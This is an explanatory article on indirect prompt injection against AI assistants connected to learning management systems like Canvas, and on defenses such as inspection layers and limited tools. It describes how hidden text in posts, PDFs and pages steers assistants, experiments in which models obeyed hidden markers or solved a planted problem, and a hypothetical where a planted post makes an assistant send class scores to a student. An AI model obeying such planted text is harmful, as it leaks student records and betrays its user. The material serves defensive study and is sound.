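# Prompt injection through tool results in AI assistants connected to learning management systems, and the inspection of those results

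## AI assistants connected to a learning management system

A learning management system (LMS) is software that holds a school's courses, assignments, submissions, grades and messages. Canvas, made by Instructure, is among the largest. More than 8,000 schools use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Canvas deal pushes AI deeper into schools*. Other systems include Moodle, Brightspace and Blackboard. Instructors can now type requests in ordinary language to an AI assistant connected to an LMS, and a language model looks up discussion posts, drafts a page or moves a deadline.

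The model behind an AI assistant connected to a learning management system (LMS) has to read text that other people wrote, and some of that text can contain instructions aimed at the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A student who can post in a course forum can, in principle, write something that changes what the instructor's assistant does. One defense is an inspection layer, which is software between the LMS and the model that examines each piece of text before the model reads it. Another is to limit what the assistant can do if malicious text gets through. How much either defense matters depends on how the assistant connects to the LMS and whose permissions it uses.

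### Roles in an LMS

What a person can see and change in an LMS depends on their role. Students read the course material, post in discussions, hand in work and message people. Instructors also edit the course, see every submission and grade it. Designers build course pages without teaching. Cal Poly Humboldt's *Canvas Roles and Permissions* gives designers no power over grades and separates teaching assistants who may edit grades from those who may not. Administrators work above the course level, managing accounts, deciding what each role may do and choosing which outside tools the school installs.

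Role permissions vary from school to school. Instructure's *Canvas Course Role Permissions* lists the default permissions for each standard role, but administrators can also create their own roles, so an "instructor" may not have quite the same permissions at two schools. These differences matter because an AI assistant usually acts under the role of the person using it.

### One turn of the tool loop

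A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) uses "agent" only for a system built on such a model that also remembers earlier turns, carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by calling outside tools. The agent calls these tools in a loop, which might start when an instructor asks which students in this week's discussion are still confused by the reading.

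1. The client (the application the instructor is typing into) sends the model the question, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. One tool might list the discussions in a course, and another the posts in a discussion.
2. The model writes a tool call: the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as the course and the discussion. The model doesn't run anything. It produces a piece of structured text and stops.
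3. Software outside the model turns the call into a request to the LMS's application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs, as opposed to people, use the LMS. The request carries a credential, and the LMS checks what the owner of that credential may see.
4. The LMS sends back the posts. This is the tool result, and the client adds it to the conversation.
5. The model runs again over the whole conversation, which now includes everything the students wrote. It either answers the instructor or writes another tool call, and the loop goes round again.

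A developer's walkthrough of a small demonstration agent, *AI Agent*, includes code for this loop using Anthropic's API. The first pass ends when the model calls a tool, and the second ends when it finishes its answer. The program allows up to ten passes per question.

Read tools only fetch data, while write tools change or send something. The loop itself does not separate the two. After reading forty posts, the model can immediately draft a reply to one student or move a deadline for every student, if the client offers it tools for that and doesn't ask the user first. The posts also stay in the conversation, so text the model read on the second pass is still in its input on the sixth.

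Moodle, Brightspace and Blackboard also have APIs, and an assistant with a credential for any of them would go through the same steps as it does with Canvas.

### Why a forum post can act as an instruction

In step 5, the model receives the developer's instructions, the instructor's question and the students' posts as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers show where each part begins, and AI companies train their models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model follows this order of authority only as a learned tendency, which no separate software enforces. The demonstration code in *AI Agent* even returns the tool result to the model in a message with the role "user", the same role used for the human's messages.

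Programmers have largely solved a similar problem with databases. A careful programmer sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never executes the data. This isn't possible with a language model, which receives instructions and data by the same route.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result doesn't work well either, because instructions in course content are often exactly what the user wants it to take into account. An assignment page tells students to write 800 words and hand in a PDF. A student who asks for help planning the assignment would be badly served by an assistant that disregarded this. The model has to judge, from wording and position, which directions belong to the task and which ones somebody has planted. (A planted instruction, from here on, is a piece of text inside course content or a tool result that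 someone put there to steer the assistant.)

Prompt injection can also be direct, meaning that the person typing is the attacker. For example, Canvas lets teachers build chatbots and specify how they should behave with students, and a student might type a message designed to make such a chatbot drop its teacher's rules. This may do real damage, but the student is working through a chatbot meant for students. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text for the assistant to find instead of talking to it. The assistant then reads that text while working for somebody else, quite possibly somebody with far more power in the course.

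*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". It showed that instructions placed in material an application retrieves in ordinary use could steer Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools. Assistants at the time mostly read web pages and answered questions. The mechanism hasn't changed, but an assistant with write tools in a course can be steered into altering the course as well as giving a wrong answer.

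Chu traces every attack on the tool-execution layer, in a corpus of 116 papers on agent security, to one cause, "principal trust inversion", where a principal is the party an agent is supposed to act for. Chu sorted the papers into layers without a second reader to check the sorting, so the claim about every attack warrants a little caution. The term fits attacks on LMS assistants, in which text from a student gets the influence that should belong to the instructor.

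In May 2026, Canvas suffered an attack of a much older kind that is related to prompt injection. According to ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), an attacker used a free teacher account to put malicious code into a support ticket. When a support agent opened the ticket, the code ran in the agent's browser, and the attacker obtained an API key and began downloading data. The attack involved no language model, but it followed the same pattern as prompt injection, in which an outsider's text reaches a reader with more privileges and the software fails to keep content and commands apart. Web developers can reliably prevent that kind of bug by neutralising any code in a text before displaying it. Nobody has yet found an equally reliable remedy for text that a language model reads.

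### An agent inside the LMS: IgniteAI Agent

Course content reaches a model most directly when the LMS company builds the assistant itself. Instructure built IgniteAI Agent, a conversational assistant inside Canvas. Administrators in the United States and Latin America had access to it from January 2026, and Instructure (2026) announced its launch on March 12. It runs on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosting AI models and agents, and can use more than 500 Canvas APIs, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*. Most of the advertised uses are routine tasks, such as building modules or shifting due dates, but the launch statement also lists "discussion reviews", which require the agent to read what students wrote.

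Schools can give the Agent to anyone whose role derives from that of administrator, teacher or designer, as Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America* explains. Students aren't on the list. On permissions, Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* is clear: the Agent can take only those actions that its user is authorised to take. (Instructure has added some limits beyond that, including a bar on changing grades in the Gradebook.)

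This rule is sensible, and it stops a student from using a planted instruction to make an instructor's assistant do something the instructor couldn't do. But it doesn't separate the instructor's wishes from anybody else's. If a planted instruction leads the Agent to make a change that the instructor is allowed to make, Canvas receives a valid request from an authorised account and has no reason to refuse it. Computer security has long called a program in this position a "confused deputy", because it holds real authority and uses it on behalf of the wrong person.

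Fewer schools may have the Agent now than in the spring. In April, Instructure divided Canvas into three tiers and included the Agent only in the top tier, Canvas Next (*What We Shared at the April 2026 New & Next Showcase*, 2026). Free access for American schools has since ended. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI* gives the end date as July 31, a month later than Instructure first announced. Stevens chose Canvas Core, which does not include the Agent.

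At schools that do have it, the Agent seems to be gaining capabilities. Instructure's list of limits had ruled out connections to third-party tools and large operations across many courses. After the company's 2026 conference, ListEdTech described an Agent that could restructure modules in 50 courses at once, and a plan to let Instructure's agents communicate with outside products such as Microsoft's. Instructure paid for the ListEdTech author's travel, and companies may present features at their own conferences before customers have them. If the outside connections are in general use, the Agent's tool results will include text from well beyond the course.

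### Outside assistants: LTI and MCP

A school can also bring in another company's assistant, and two standards exist for this. The two do quite different things, although announcements tend to call both "integrations".

Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI) is the older one. The standards body 1EdTech develops it. Edfinity's *Getting started with Canvas LTI integration* describes how it lets an LMS open an outside application without making the student log in again. At launch, the LMS typically sends the application the user's identity, the course they came from and their role in it. The launch alone doesn't let the application browse the course.

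The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an assistant discover and call tools offered by a server, which is a program that stands between the assistant and a data source. In the tool loop above, an MCP server would handle step 3 and return the result as text in step 4. LTI, by contrast, takes a person from the LMS to an application.

Claude for Education, Anthropic's version of Claude for universities, uses both LTI and MCP. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Education* (July 2025) announced an LTI link to Canvas and MCP links to Panopto, which holds lecture recordings, and to the publisher Wiley. In Anthropic's *Set up the Claude LTI in Canvas by Instructure*, an administrator creates an LTI key, adds Claude to the course menu and the assignment editor, and copies identifiers into Claude's settings. None of these steps gives Claude access to posts or submissions through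 the API. A Claude window opened this way sits beside the course content, and a classmate's text would presumably reach it only if someone pasted it in or another connection fetched it.

Those other connections act with the user's permissions too. The University of Pittsburgh's *Claude for Education available Connectors* says that each connector reaches only the data that the current user may see. Its list has no LMS, but it includes a planned read-only connector for Microsoft 365 email and shared documents, much of which other people write.

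Atomic Jolt's *Bring AI to Canvas LMS* introduces an MCP server that lets schools connect outside assistants, such as Claude Desktop, to Canvas data and functions. The server uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an application's access without sharing a password. The assistant can then call Canvas tools, read the results and call more tools, all in a client that neither the school nor Instructure built.

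It is hard to tell how many schools connect AI assistants to their learning management systems. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reported on Instructure's first analysis of which external tools higher-education users integrate into Canvas most often, and no AI tool made the top 100. This is decent evidence that outside assistants have not taken over the LMS, but weaker evidence about exposure to planted instructions, because a ranking of external tools leaves out Instructure's own Agent and probably anything an instructor runs privately on a laptop.

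### A server on the user's own computer: canvas-mcp

The best-documented example of the laptop kind is canvas-mcp, an open-source MCP server created by Vishal Sachdev. A user installs it, gives it a Canvas access token and connects it to a client such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. The May 2026 version had 88 tools, according to PyPI's *Canvas MCP Server*. Version 1.16.1, from November 2026, has up to 128, though Glama's *Canvas MCP Server* notes that the default set-up offers fewer. The read tools fetch discussion posts, pages and student submissions. The write tools can grade submissions in bulk, message students, post announcements and edit pages. Several releases have tightened the write tools to guard against prompt injection.

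In May the project also ran a public server that anyone could use without installing anything. The maintainers have since retired it because a public endpoint without access control would have exposed the tool that runs code. An institution can still host a shared copy behind its own login, with each user supplying their own token.

An assistant's permissions depend on its API token, a string of characters that stands in for a login. A program that presents the token acts as the person who created it. University of Florida's *API Tokens* warns that someone who gets hold of one could read sensitive information, send messages or alter data in that person's name. University of Missouri System's *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens* objects to the tokens altogether because they bypass multi-factor authentication, offer no fine control over what they permit, and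 are what a growing number of AI services ask users to hand over. It seems possible to limit the permissions somewhat, since BYU-Idaho's *Canvas API Token Request Process* gives students read-only tokens.

Tokens became harder to get in 2026. Ohio State University's *CarmenCanvas* (2026) reports that Instructure expired all existing personal tokens and that new ones at the university last at most 90 days. The canvas-mcp documentation gives a 30-day limit at the University of Illinois, which it also attributes to Instructure. Ohio State and Florida give students no tokens at all, which protects students' accounts but also prevents students from using canvas-mcp's student tools. The people at those universities who can still run a server like canvas-mcp are therefore mostly instructors and other staff, whose accounts can read what every student in a course has written and can change the most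 in response.

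## How other people's text reaches the model

Students post in discussion forums, but they also name the files they upload, comment on each other's work and sometimes edit course pages. For each kind of text, it helps to know who can write it and whether the instructor would see the same words in Canvas that the model receives, because an instructor who can see a suspicious sentence has a chance of catching it.

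### Sources of text in a course

This section uses the server canvas-mcp as its example because its public documentation describes each tool. The tool names below come from its current listing on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, and from an older description, Glama's *Canvas MCP Tools Documentation*. Other Canvas servers offer similar tools under other names. The second column gives the usual arrangement, which a school can often change.

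| Text | Who can write it | Tool that returns it | Would a person see the same text in Canvas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts | Students and staff | `list_discussion_entries`, `get_discussion_entry_details` | Usually, unless the author hid part of it |
| Typed submissions | The student | `get_student_submission` | Usually, unless the author hid part of it |
| Attachments | The student | Code run through `execute_typescript` | Not necessarily, since a PDF can hold text that the page doesn't show |
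| Peer-review comments | Student reviewers | `get_peer_review_comments` | Usually, though the instructor may never open them |
| Inbox messages | Anyone allowed to message the user | `get_conversation_details` | Usually |
| Display names | The school, or users where it lets them edit their names | `list_users`, `get_group_members` | Yes |
| File names | Whoever uploads the file | `list_group_files` | Yes, though Canvas may shorten a long one |
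| Pages | Instructors and designers, sometimes students | `get_page_content`, `get_page_details` | Not necessarily, since HTML can hold text that a browser doesn't show |
| Syllabus | Instructors and designers | `get_syllabus`, `get_course_details` | Not necessarily, as with pages |
| Announcements | Instructors | `list_announcements` | Not necessarily, as with pages |
| Third-party content | An outside company or its users | `list_module_items` lists the item; reading the content may take another tool | Often not: the person sees the tool, and the model may get only a title or link |
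| Error messages | Canvas, the MCP server or software in between | Any tool, when it fails | Seldom |

Students can write more of this text than the layout of a course suggests. Instructors or designers normally write the pages, but an instructor can let others edit them, so an assistant would be wrong to treat every page as the instructor's own words. The result of `get_page_details` includes the page's editing roles. Announcements are more dependable because, according to the release notes on Glama, Canvas silently turns a student's attempt at an announcement into an ordinary discussion topic. The server can also read anonymous discussions, where the model may not see an author's name.

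A model reads names along with everything else in a tool result, though hardly anyone reads them as prose. OWASP's *MCP06:2025* (2025), a page of security guidance on prompt injection in MCP systems, lists metadata alongside uploaded files and retrieved documents as a possible carrier of hidden instructions. canvas-mcp has an optional privacy setting that replaces students' names with codes before a result reaches the client. The setting is meant to protect student data, but it should also keep instructions planted in a display name from reaching the model.

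An instructor may never read an inbox message that the model has read. Glama's *Changelog* (2025) describes another Canvas server in which the tool that opens a conversation automatically marks it as read. An instructor who asks for a summary of the morning's messages could then find no unread mail and have no particular reason to open the one message that contained a planted instruction. Version 1.13.0 of canvas-mcp, a security release, removed its own automatic marking.

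Error messages enter the conversation by the same route as other tool results, though they hardly look like anybody's writing. The developers of one Canvas server had to add handling for errors that arrived as HTML pages or plain text instead of the expected structured data, according to its change log on Glama. An error could carry a student's words if it repeated, for example, the name of a file that failed to open. No documented case of this in an LMS has turned up, but *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* (Crosley, 2026) describes a 2026 case from software development, in which a release of jqwik, a Java testing library, printed a planted instruction to disregard earlier instructions. A coding agent that ran the tests would have read that line as part of the output.

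The design of a tool also affects how much of this text the model receives at once. Glama's *canvas mcp* describes a read-only server with a tool that fetches an entire course in one call, for "deep questions". A student who asks such an assistant about the grading policy may therefore give the model the forum posts as well. At the other extreme, canvas-mcp can run a program on the user's computer that goes through submissions and returns only a summary. Its developers estimate that loading 90 submissions into the conversation would take 1.35 million tokens, against 3,500 for the summary. They did this to save tokens, but a planted instruction in a submission can't steer a model that never receives the submission. (It could still get through if the program copied part of the submission into its output.)

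### When the visible page and the extracted text differ

Canvas stores pages and formatted posts as HTML, which a browser turns into what people see. The HTML can include text that readers don't usually see. Styling can make words the same color as the background or too small to notice. Browsers don't display HTML comments, which are notes in the code. Alt text describes an image for people who can't see it, so sighted readers rarely come across it. An LMS may remove some HTML when a user saves a page.

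The choice of tool affects how hidden text appears to the model. `get_page_content` returns the full raw HTML, including the styling, so the model could in principle detect that a sentence is white on white. `get_page_details` strips the markup and returns at most 500 characters of plain text. That should remove comments and alt text, but a white sentence would remain, without the styling that showed it was hidden.

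Some text is invisible without any styling. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a deprecated block of characters that almost no font displays but that many language models can read. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) hid text made of these characters in various kinds of document, copied it out as a student would, and checked whether it had changed. The hidden text survived in the rich-text editors of Canvas, Blackboard and Moodle, and in Word, Google Docs and PDF, but not in posts on X. Because software treats these as ordinary characters, converting a page to plain text doesn't necessarily remove them. Software has to check for them specifically, which an inspection layer can do before it scans a result.

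PDFs have a similar problem. A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page and, usually, a text layer that software can extract without rendering the page. People use this layer to search a document, copy from it or listen to it with a screen reader. The layer may not match the visible text, or even follow the same order.

Assistants also read files in different ways. One might extract the text, another might process an image of each page, and a third might do both. In *Want AI-proof assignments?*, a tutorial on hiding text in assignments, Huo (2025) notes that Microsoft's Copilot does not pick up the hidden text. The same attachment might therefore steer one instructor's assistant but not a colleague's.

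People hide prompts in the kinds of documents that students submit. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, reports finding them in doctoral and coursework theses, including one apparently meant to interfere with AI summaries. It also reports prompts that job applicants had hidden in CVs, nearly always to get themselves recommended. Not every author was trying to cheat, since one document contained a prompt intended to reveal whether a reviewer had used a language model. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes a classroom scenario in which a student submits homework containing a prompt for an AI grader, in white text so that a human grader won't see it. This evidence gives good reason to expect hidden prompts in submissions, but little idea of how often instructors' assistants encounter them.

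### Howard's quiz experiment

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 18, 2026) describes a small experiment with hidden text in a school assignment. The experimenters used two PDFs of an Algebra II quiz, both showing five problems, an example marked as ungraded and an optional challenge. Quiz A, the control, contained nothing else. Quiz B looked identical when the experimenters compared the rendered pages, but they had altered its text layer.

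One hidden addition to Quiz B was an extra part to the third problem, which asked any AI solver to identify its provider and version. Another asked for a cryptographic signature, and a third was an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. In the underlying text, the experimenters also swapped the order of two visible questions and added a sixth problem, which asked the reader to solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0 and show all steps.

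Claude and OpenAI's Codex both received each PDF in a fresh session. The request was always to prepare a complete worked answer sheet, including the optional challenge if possible, and it didn't mention hidden text.

Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in Quiz A and Quiz B. With Quiz B, neither repeated the film phrase, attempted the signature or visibly answered the question about its identity. Both kept the visible questions in their printed order and left out the ungraded example, but they also solved the hidden sixth problem correctly, with roots 3 and 8.

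Both assistants noted in their answer sheets that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the page. Claude wrote that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions", but it did the problem anyway.

Howard acknowledges the study's limits. The experimenters ran each assistant once in each condition, producing four answer sheets, far too few to estimate a failure rate. They could not control how either assistant processed the PDFs internally. The answer sheets show what the assistants produced, but not every step they took to produce it. Other versions of the same systems might behave differently.

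One could also object that the assistants did nothing wrong. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a human tutor who found a sixth problem in the file might well have solved it and added a note, as Claude did. Howard complains that the file added work that wasn't on the student-facing page, and that nobody had authorized this. Both readings seem fair to me, and the pattern is useful under either one.

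The requests that both assistants ignored were odd, and several were plainly addressed to an AI. The hidden item that got through was an algebra problem that looked like the rest of the quiz and fitted the user's request. Software that searches for commands aimed at an AI would be unlikely to flag it. The main clue was that the problem appeared in the text layer but not on the page.

### Instructors who hide text in assignments

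Many of the people who hide text in course materials are instructors trying to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the answer. They add an instruction that students shouldn't see and that leaves a recognizable trace in the chatbot's reply. Instructors often call this a "Trojan horse".

Mein-MMO's *Students secretly rely on AI, but a professor has had enough* describes the case of Will Teague, a historian at the state university in San Angelo, Texas, who wrote in HuffPost about using hidden text to catch AI-written papers. He wrote that he identified 33 of 122 papers as AI-generated this way, and that another 14 students then confessed. In 2026, Jason Gibson put hidden white text in a midterm at Alcorn State University, and many students lost points. AfroTech reports that he showed the class the text, invited appeals, and adjusted one student's score after she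 explained that her device's dark mode had affected whether the text appeared.

Other instructors try to make the chatbot fail. In The Renegade Coder's *Experimenting With Hidden Prompts on Exams*, an instructor hides prompts in exam questions to push bots towards wrong answers. Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) describes IntegrityShield, a system that makes changes to a document that human readers don't notice but that mislead AI systems in predictable ways.

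Aiersilan and colleagues built SteganoPrompt, a tool that lets instructors hide a message in an assignment using the invisible characters described above. They call this prompt injection with "an inverted threat model" because the document's legitimate author hides the instruction. The default message is an instruction for the chatbot to remind the student to do their own work and to end its reply with a fixed marker. The instructor can then search submissions for the marker.

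Whether this works depends heavily on the model. In tests completed by the end of July 2026, each model received each of four assignments three times. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models produced the marker in every trial, while the latest GPT-5 models never did, probably because OpenAI removes the invisible characters before they reach the model. By August, Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden characters with instructions it had not acted on, and summarized those instructions. Grok 4.5 and two Gemini models still followed the hidden text every time when the user added no warning.

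These results are limited evidence about assistants connected to an LMS, because the experimenters put each assignment in the user's own message, as a student does when pasting it into a chatbot. An assistant that fetches the same assignment through a tool receives it as a tool result, and AI companies train models to give tool results less authority than user messages. Compliance could well be lower in that case, but the experiment didn't measure it.

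An instructor's hidden text also complicates the idea of an attack. The instructor has authority over the course and may set conditions on how students do the work, but the assistant is working for the student, who never agreed to let it follow someone else's secret instructions. If the assistant obeys the text, it helps collect evidence against its own user, and if it reports the text, as Claude Opus 5 did, it reveals the instructor's method. A planted instruction is therefore not always hostile, and the assistant may not be able to tell from the wording alone who wrote it or why. Knowing the author helps, since an instruction on an instructor's assignment page should be read differently from the same words in a classmate's post.

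Hidden text can also reach assistants it wasn't meant for. An instructor who asks an assistant to draft a model answer from the assignment page may get the telltale marker in the draft. A colleague who inherits the course might not know the text is there.

The most serious objection is that these traps can mislead disabled students. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* explains that screen readers, which turn text into speech, don't announce changes of color or size by default, so a blind student hears the white text along with the real instructions and can't tell them apart. Students who use their own colors and fonts to make reading easier may see it too. Either group may follow the planted instruction in good faith and then appear to have cheated. False alt text, another trap for AI, gives screen-reader users wrong information about an image.

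The University of Oregon says that offering a clean version on request doesn't solve this, because students would have to disclose a disability to get it, and someone might suddenly need a screen reader halfway through a quiz. Invisible Unicode characters avoid the problem of hidden text showing up in dark mode, but Aiersilan and colleagues tested only models and distribution channels, not screen readers, so their tests don't show whether the method is accessible.

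Some objections are about principle. Watkins, in *Deceptive Assessment Has No Place in Education*, argues that instructors who oppose AI should explain their reasons to students instead of trying to trick them. He adds that the tricks are easy to get around and that newer models may ignore them. The SteganoPrompt experiments partly support him, since a short request to disregard instructions in the pasted text stopped the marker from appearing in nearly every trial. Aiersilan and colleagues also want instructors to announce the policy in the syllabus and to treat a match as a reason to talk to the student, never as a verdict. They accept that the announcement may prompt a student to add such a request, but they think deterring students is worth more than catching them.

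Instructors can also address the chatbot openly. In *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, Watkins (2026) describes visibly labeling each assignment with the permitted level of AI use and exploring ways to make the same expectations explicit to chatbots and agents. An assistant might still ignore such a label, but it gets the same instructions as the student, and a screen reader can read them aloud without misleading anyone.

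### What Snyk's warnings about Canvas skills establish

A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a longer job, such as grading a whole class. canvas-mcp comes with several, and the directory skills.sh publishes security audits of them by the company Snyk. Snyk's *canvas-discussion-facilitator* (2026), dated March 3, gives the discussion skill a medium-risk warning for "third-party content exposure". The skill has the agent read discussion posts and then draft replies or take other actions, so "untrusted discussion posts could inject instructions". Snyk's *canvas-bulk-grading* (2026) gives the same warning about a skill that uses submissions and attachments to decide grades.

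Snyk's *canvas-lms* (2026) covers a skill that works with a different Canvas server and reads pages, modules and the syllabus. It gives the same warning, plus one about software that the skill downloads and runs during setup. The second problem is serious but unrelated to what students write.

Snyk bases its exposure warnings on the skills' own directions, which it cites step by step. It correctly shows that these skills give other people's text to an agent that can act on it, which is worth knowing before installing one. The warnings don't report an attack, and none describes a planted post, a model that followed one or a grade that changed as a result. The warnings include figures of 0.80 for each of the two canvas-mcp skills and 0.90 for canvas-lms, but it would be wrong to read these as the chance that an attack succeeds.

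Snyk's *content-sanitization* (2026) gives the same warning, again with a figure of 0.80, to a defensive skill that cleans up text from the web before an agent uses it. The warning is accurate because such a skill has to handle untrusted text, but it doesn't help a school tell a careful design from a careless one.

The March audits are also older than canvas-mcp's main defenses. PyPI's *A Model Context Protocol server for Canvas LMS integration* (2026) lists version 1.3.0 as the latest release in May, and the developers only began labeling text from Canvas as data in version 1.9.0. The agent still reads the labeled posts, so the exposure remains, but the labels may make it less likely to obey instructions in them. Checking this takes a different kind of test, in which someone plants instructions in a trial course, runs the skill and records what the agent does.

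## What a planted instruction can make the assistant do

A planted instruction has no effect unless the model follows it, and the damage then depends on which tools the assistant has and what its user is allowed to do in the LMS.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, and its users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which the user had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

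A common remedy is to make the program act with the requester's authority instead of its own. LMS assistants already seem to do this, since their requests carry the user's permissions, as Glama's listing confirms for canvas-mcp. But this only works if the software can identify who made the request. If a student's post prompts a tool call, the call still uses the instructor's token.

In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that language models are extremely vulnerable to this kind of attack because they act on any text that sounds convincing. The same risk exists wherever a model with tools can read text from people the user has no reason to trust, so Willison doesn't attribute it to MCP itself.

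Checking each action more strictly doesn't necessarily help. Chu points out that attacks on agents can do harm by combining authorized actions that are each harmless alone. For example, an instructor is allowed to look up everyone's scores and to message a student. Sending one student everyone else's scores discloses private records, but an LMS that checks the two requests separately will approve both.

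### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information somewhere the attacker can see.

An assistant connected to an instructor's LMS account has access to private data and exposure to untrusted text almost by definition, since its job is to read course records and students wrote many of them. Whether it can also send data out depends on its tools. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request can do this, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. The address of the image or link can include the stolen data, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it.

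In an LMS, an attacker may not need the web to get data out. A student who plants an instruction already has an account, so the assistant could send the data to that student's inbox or post it in a forum reply. A school that cuts its assistant off from the open internet closes one route for the data but may leave others open.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft against widely used products. Willison's examples from the weeks before the article include Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official MCP server. The GitHub server met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public reports that anyone can file, access private code and publish changes. canvas-mcp can also meet all three if its operator enables the messaging tools.

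Vendors fixed nearly all the cases that Willison collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The models could still follow planted text, but the attacker no longer received any data. No vendor can block that route for people who combine tools themselves. An instructor might connect a read-only Canvas server and an email tool to the same client, a combination that neither developer had in mind.

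The three conditions apply to data theft. A planted instruction can distort a summary or a grade without any private data leaving the conversation, so an assistant that avoids combining the three conditions may still give its user bad answers.

### A worked example: one discussion and one planted instruction

In a hypothetical example, an instructor with a class of 30 uses an assistant with canvas-mcp's tools, in a client that runs them without asking for approval. In a single request, the instructor asks the assistant to summarize this week's discussion and send a reminder to anyone who hasn't posted.

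In this example, twenty-four students have posted. Student A's post begins as an ordinary comment on the reading. In its last lines, Student A addresses the assistant and asks it to send Student A the class's scores on the latest assignment, presenting the request as part of a course procedure, and the model complies.

| Call | Tool | What the call does | Does the instructor's request need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
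| 1 | `list_discussion_topics` | Finds this week's discussion | Yes |
| 2 | `list_discussion_entries` | Returns 24 posts, including Student A's | Yes |
| 3 | `list_users` | Returns the class list, which shows who hasn't posted | Yes |
| 4 | `list_submissions` | Returns the submissions to the latest assignment, with scores | No |
| 5 | `send_conversation` | Sends a reminder to six students | Yes |
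| 6 | `send_conversation` | Sends the scores to Student A | No |

The planted instruction enters the conversation with the result of call 2, and from then on it can affect everything the model writes. Call 3 would look the same with or without it. The task visibly changes at call 4, when the assistant fetches scores it doesn't need for a summary or a reminder. Instructors' assistants read submissions all the time, so this call looks wrong only when compared with what the instructor asked for.

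Afterwards the instructor gets a decent summary and a note that the reminders have gone out. If the model's answer doesn't mention call 6, the instructor has to check the client's record of tool calls or the sent messages to find it.

A more modest instruction would be harder to spot. If Student A's post had asked only for an extra sentence and a link in the reminder, the assistant would not have made calls 4 and 6. It would have used the same tools in the same order as in a run without a planted instruction, and only the text of call 5 would differ. If the post had asked the assistant to present Student A's contribution as the best of the week, every call would be the same as in that run, and only the summary would change.

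The attack might also fail. The model may recognize the instruction and ignore it, and since version 1.13.0 canvas-mcp has always produced a preview before `send_conversation` sends anything. An instructor who sees the preview of call 6 would probably stop it, but the instructor has to be able to read it. Willison's article on MCP describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which an assistant connected to WhatsApp sent a user's message history to an attacker. The client asked for approval, but the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the approval window.

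### Wrong summaries and advice

A planted instruction can distort what the assistant reports even if the assistant has no write tools. It might make the assistant leave a complaint about a group project out of a summary, or describe a weak draft as ready to hand in. The instructor or student then acts on the distorted report, and the LMS records only an ordinary user action.

*Too Easily Fooled?* tested whether hidden text in PDFs could change models' answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. In some cases a model consistently gave the answer specified in the hidden text, even though the question was easy and the answer was clearly wrong. The experiment dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. An altered summary of forty posts would be harder to spot than those wrong answers, because an instructor who asks for a summary usually wants to avoid reading the posts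 and has nothing to compare it with.

Wrong summaries also have innocent causes. A student who posts the wrong deadline by mistake can mislead an assistant as well as a classmate, even though the post contains no instruction. The hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz, unlike the wrong deadline, was put there on purpose, but it also gave the assistants no command. Both assistants solved it correctly, so checking their answers for errors would have found nothing wrong.

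### Disclosure of student records

An instructor can correct a grade or restore an edited page, but can't undo the disclosure of a student's score to a classmate. An instructor's account may also contain other private information, such as a comment on a late submission that mentions an illness, or a message that a student sent in confidence.

canvas-mcp's optional anonymization could reduce the damage, since the scores in call 4 would have codes beside them instead of names. The instructor keeps the key locally. This protects the name field better than it protects a name that a student has typed in the middle of an essay, although the server also filters some patterns of personal information from posts and submissions.

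Students' own assistants have less access, but they can still do harm. One of canvas-mcp's student tools returns the user's current grades, and another tool adds posts to a discussion. A classmate could, in principle, plant an instruction that makes the assistant use both tools to publish the user's grades to the class.

### Unauthorized messages and edits

Students have good reason to trust a message from their instructor's account. If a planted instruction gets a link into such a message, students see the right sender, the right course, and quite possibly an assignment that is really due, all of which an outside attacker would have to forge.

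If a planted instruction made the assistant change a due date, the change would probably be noticed quickly because students would ask about it, but a small change to a page might not be noticed as soon.

Edits can also outlast the conversation that produced them. Chu notes that an attack on an agent can be in place for weeks before it takes effect. For example, an instruction in a forum post could lead the assistant to copy a version of that instruction onto a course page. Any assistant that later reads the page will find the instruction among the instructor's material, and the instructor will appear as the page's latest editor.

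### An assessment of an assistant inside an LMS

srkyn (2026), in *AI/LMS Security Assessment Case Study*, describes an authorized test of an AI assistant embedded in a learning-management environment. The assessor carried it out in May 2026 from a standard user's session and reported 16 findings, rating five of them critical, six high, four medium and one informational.

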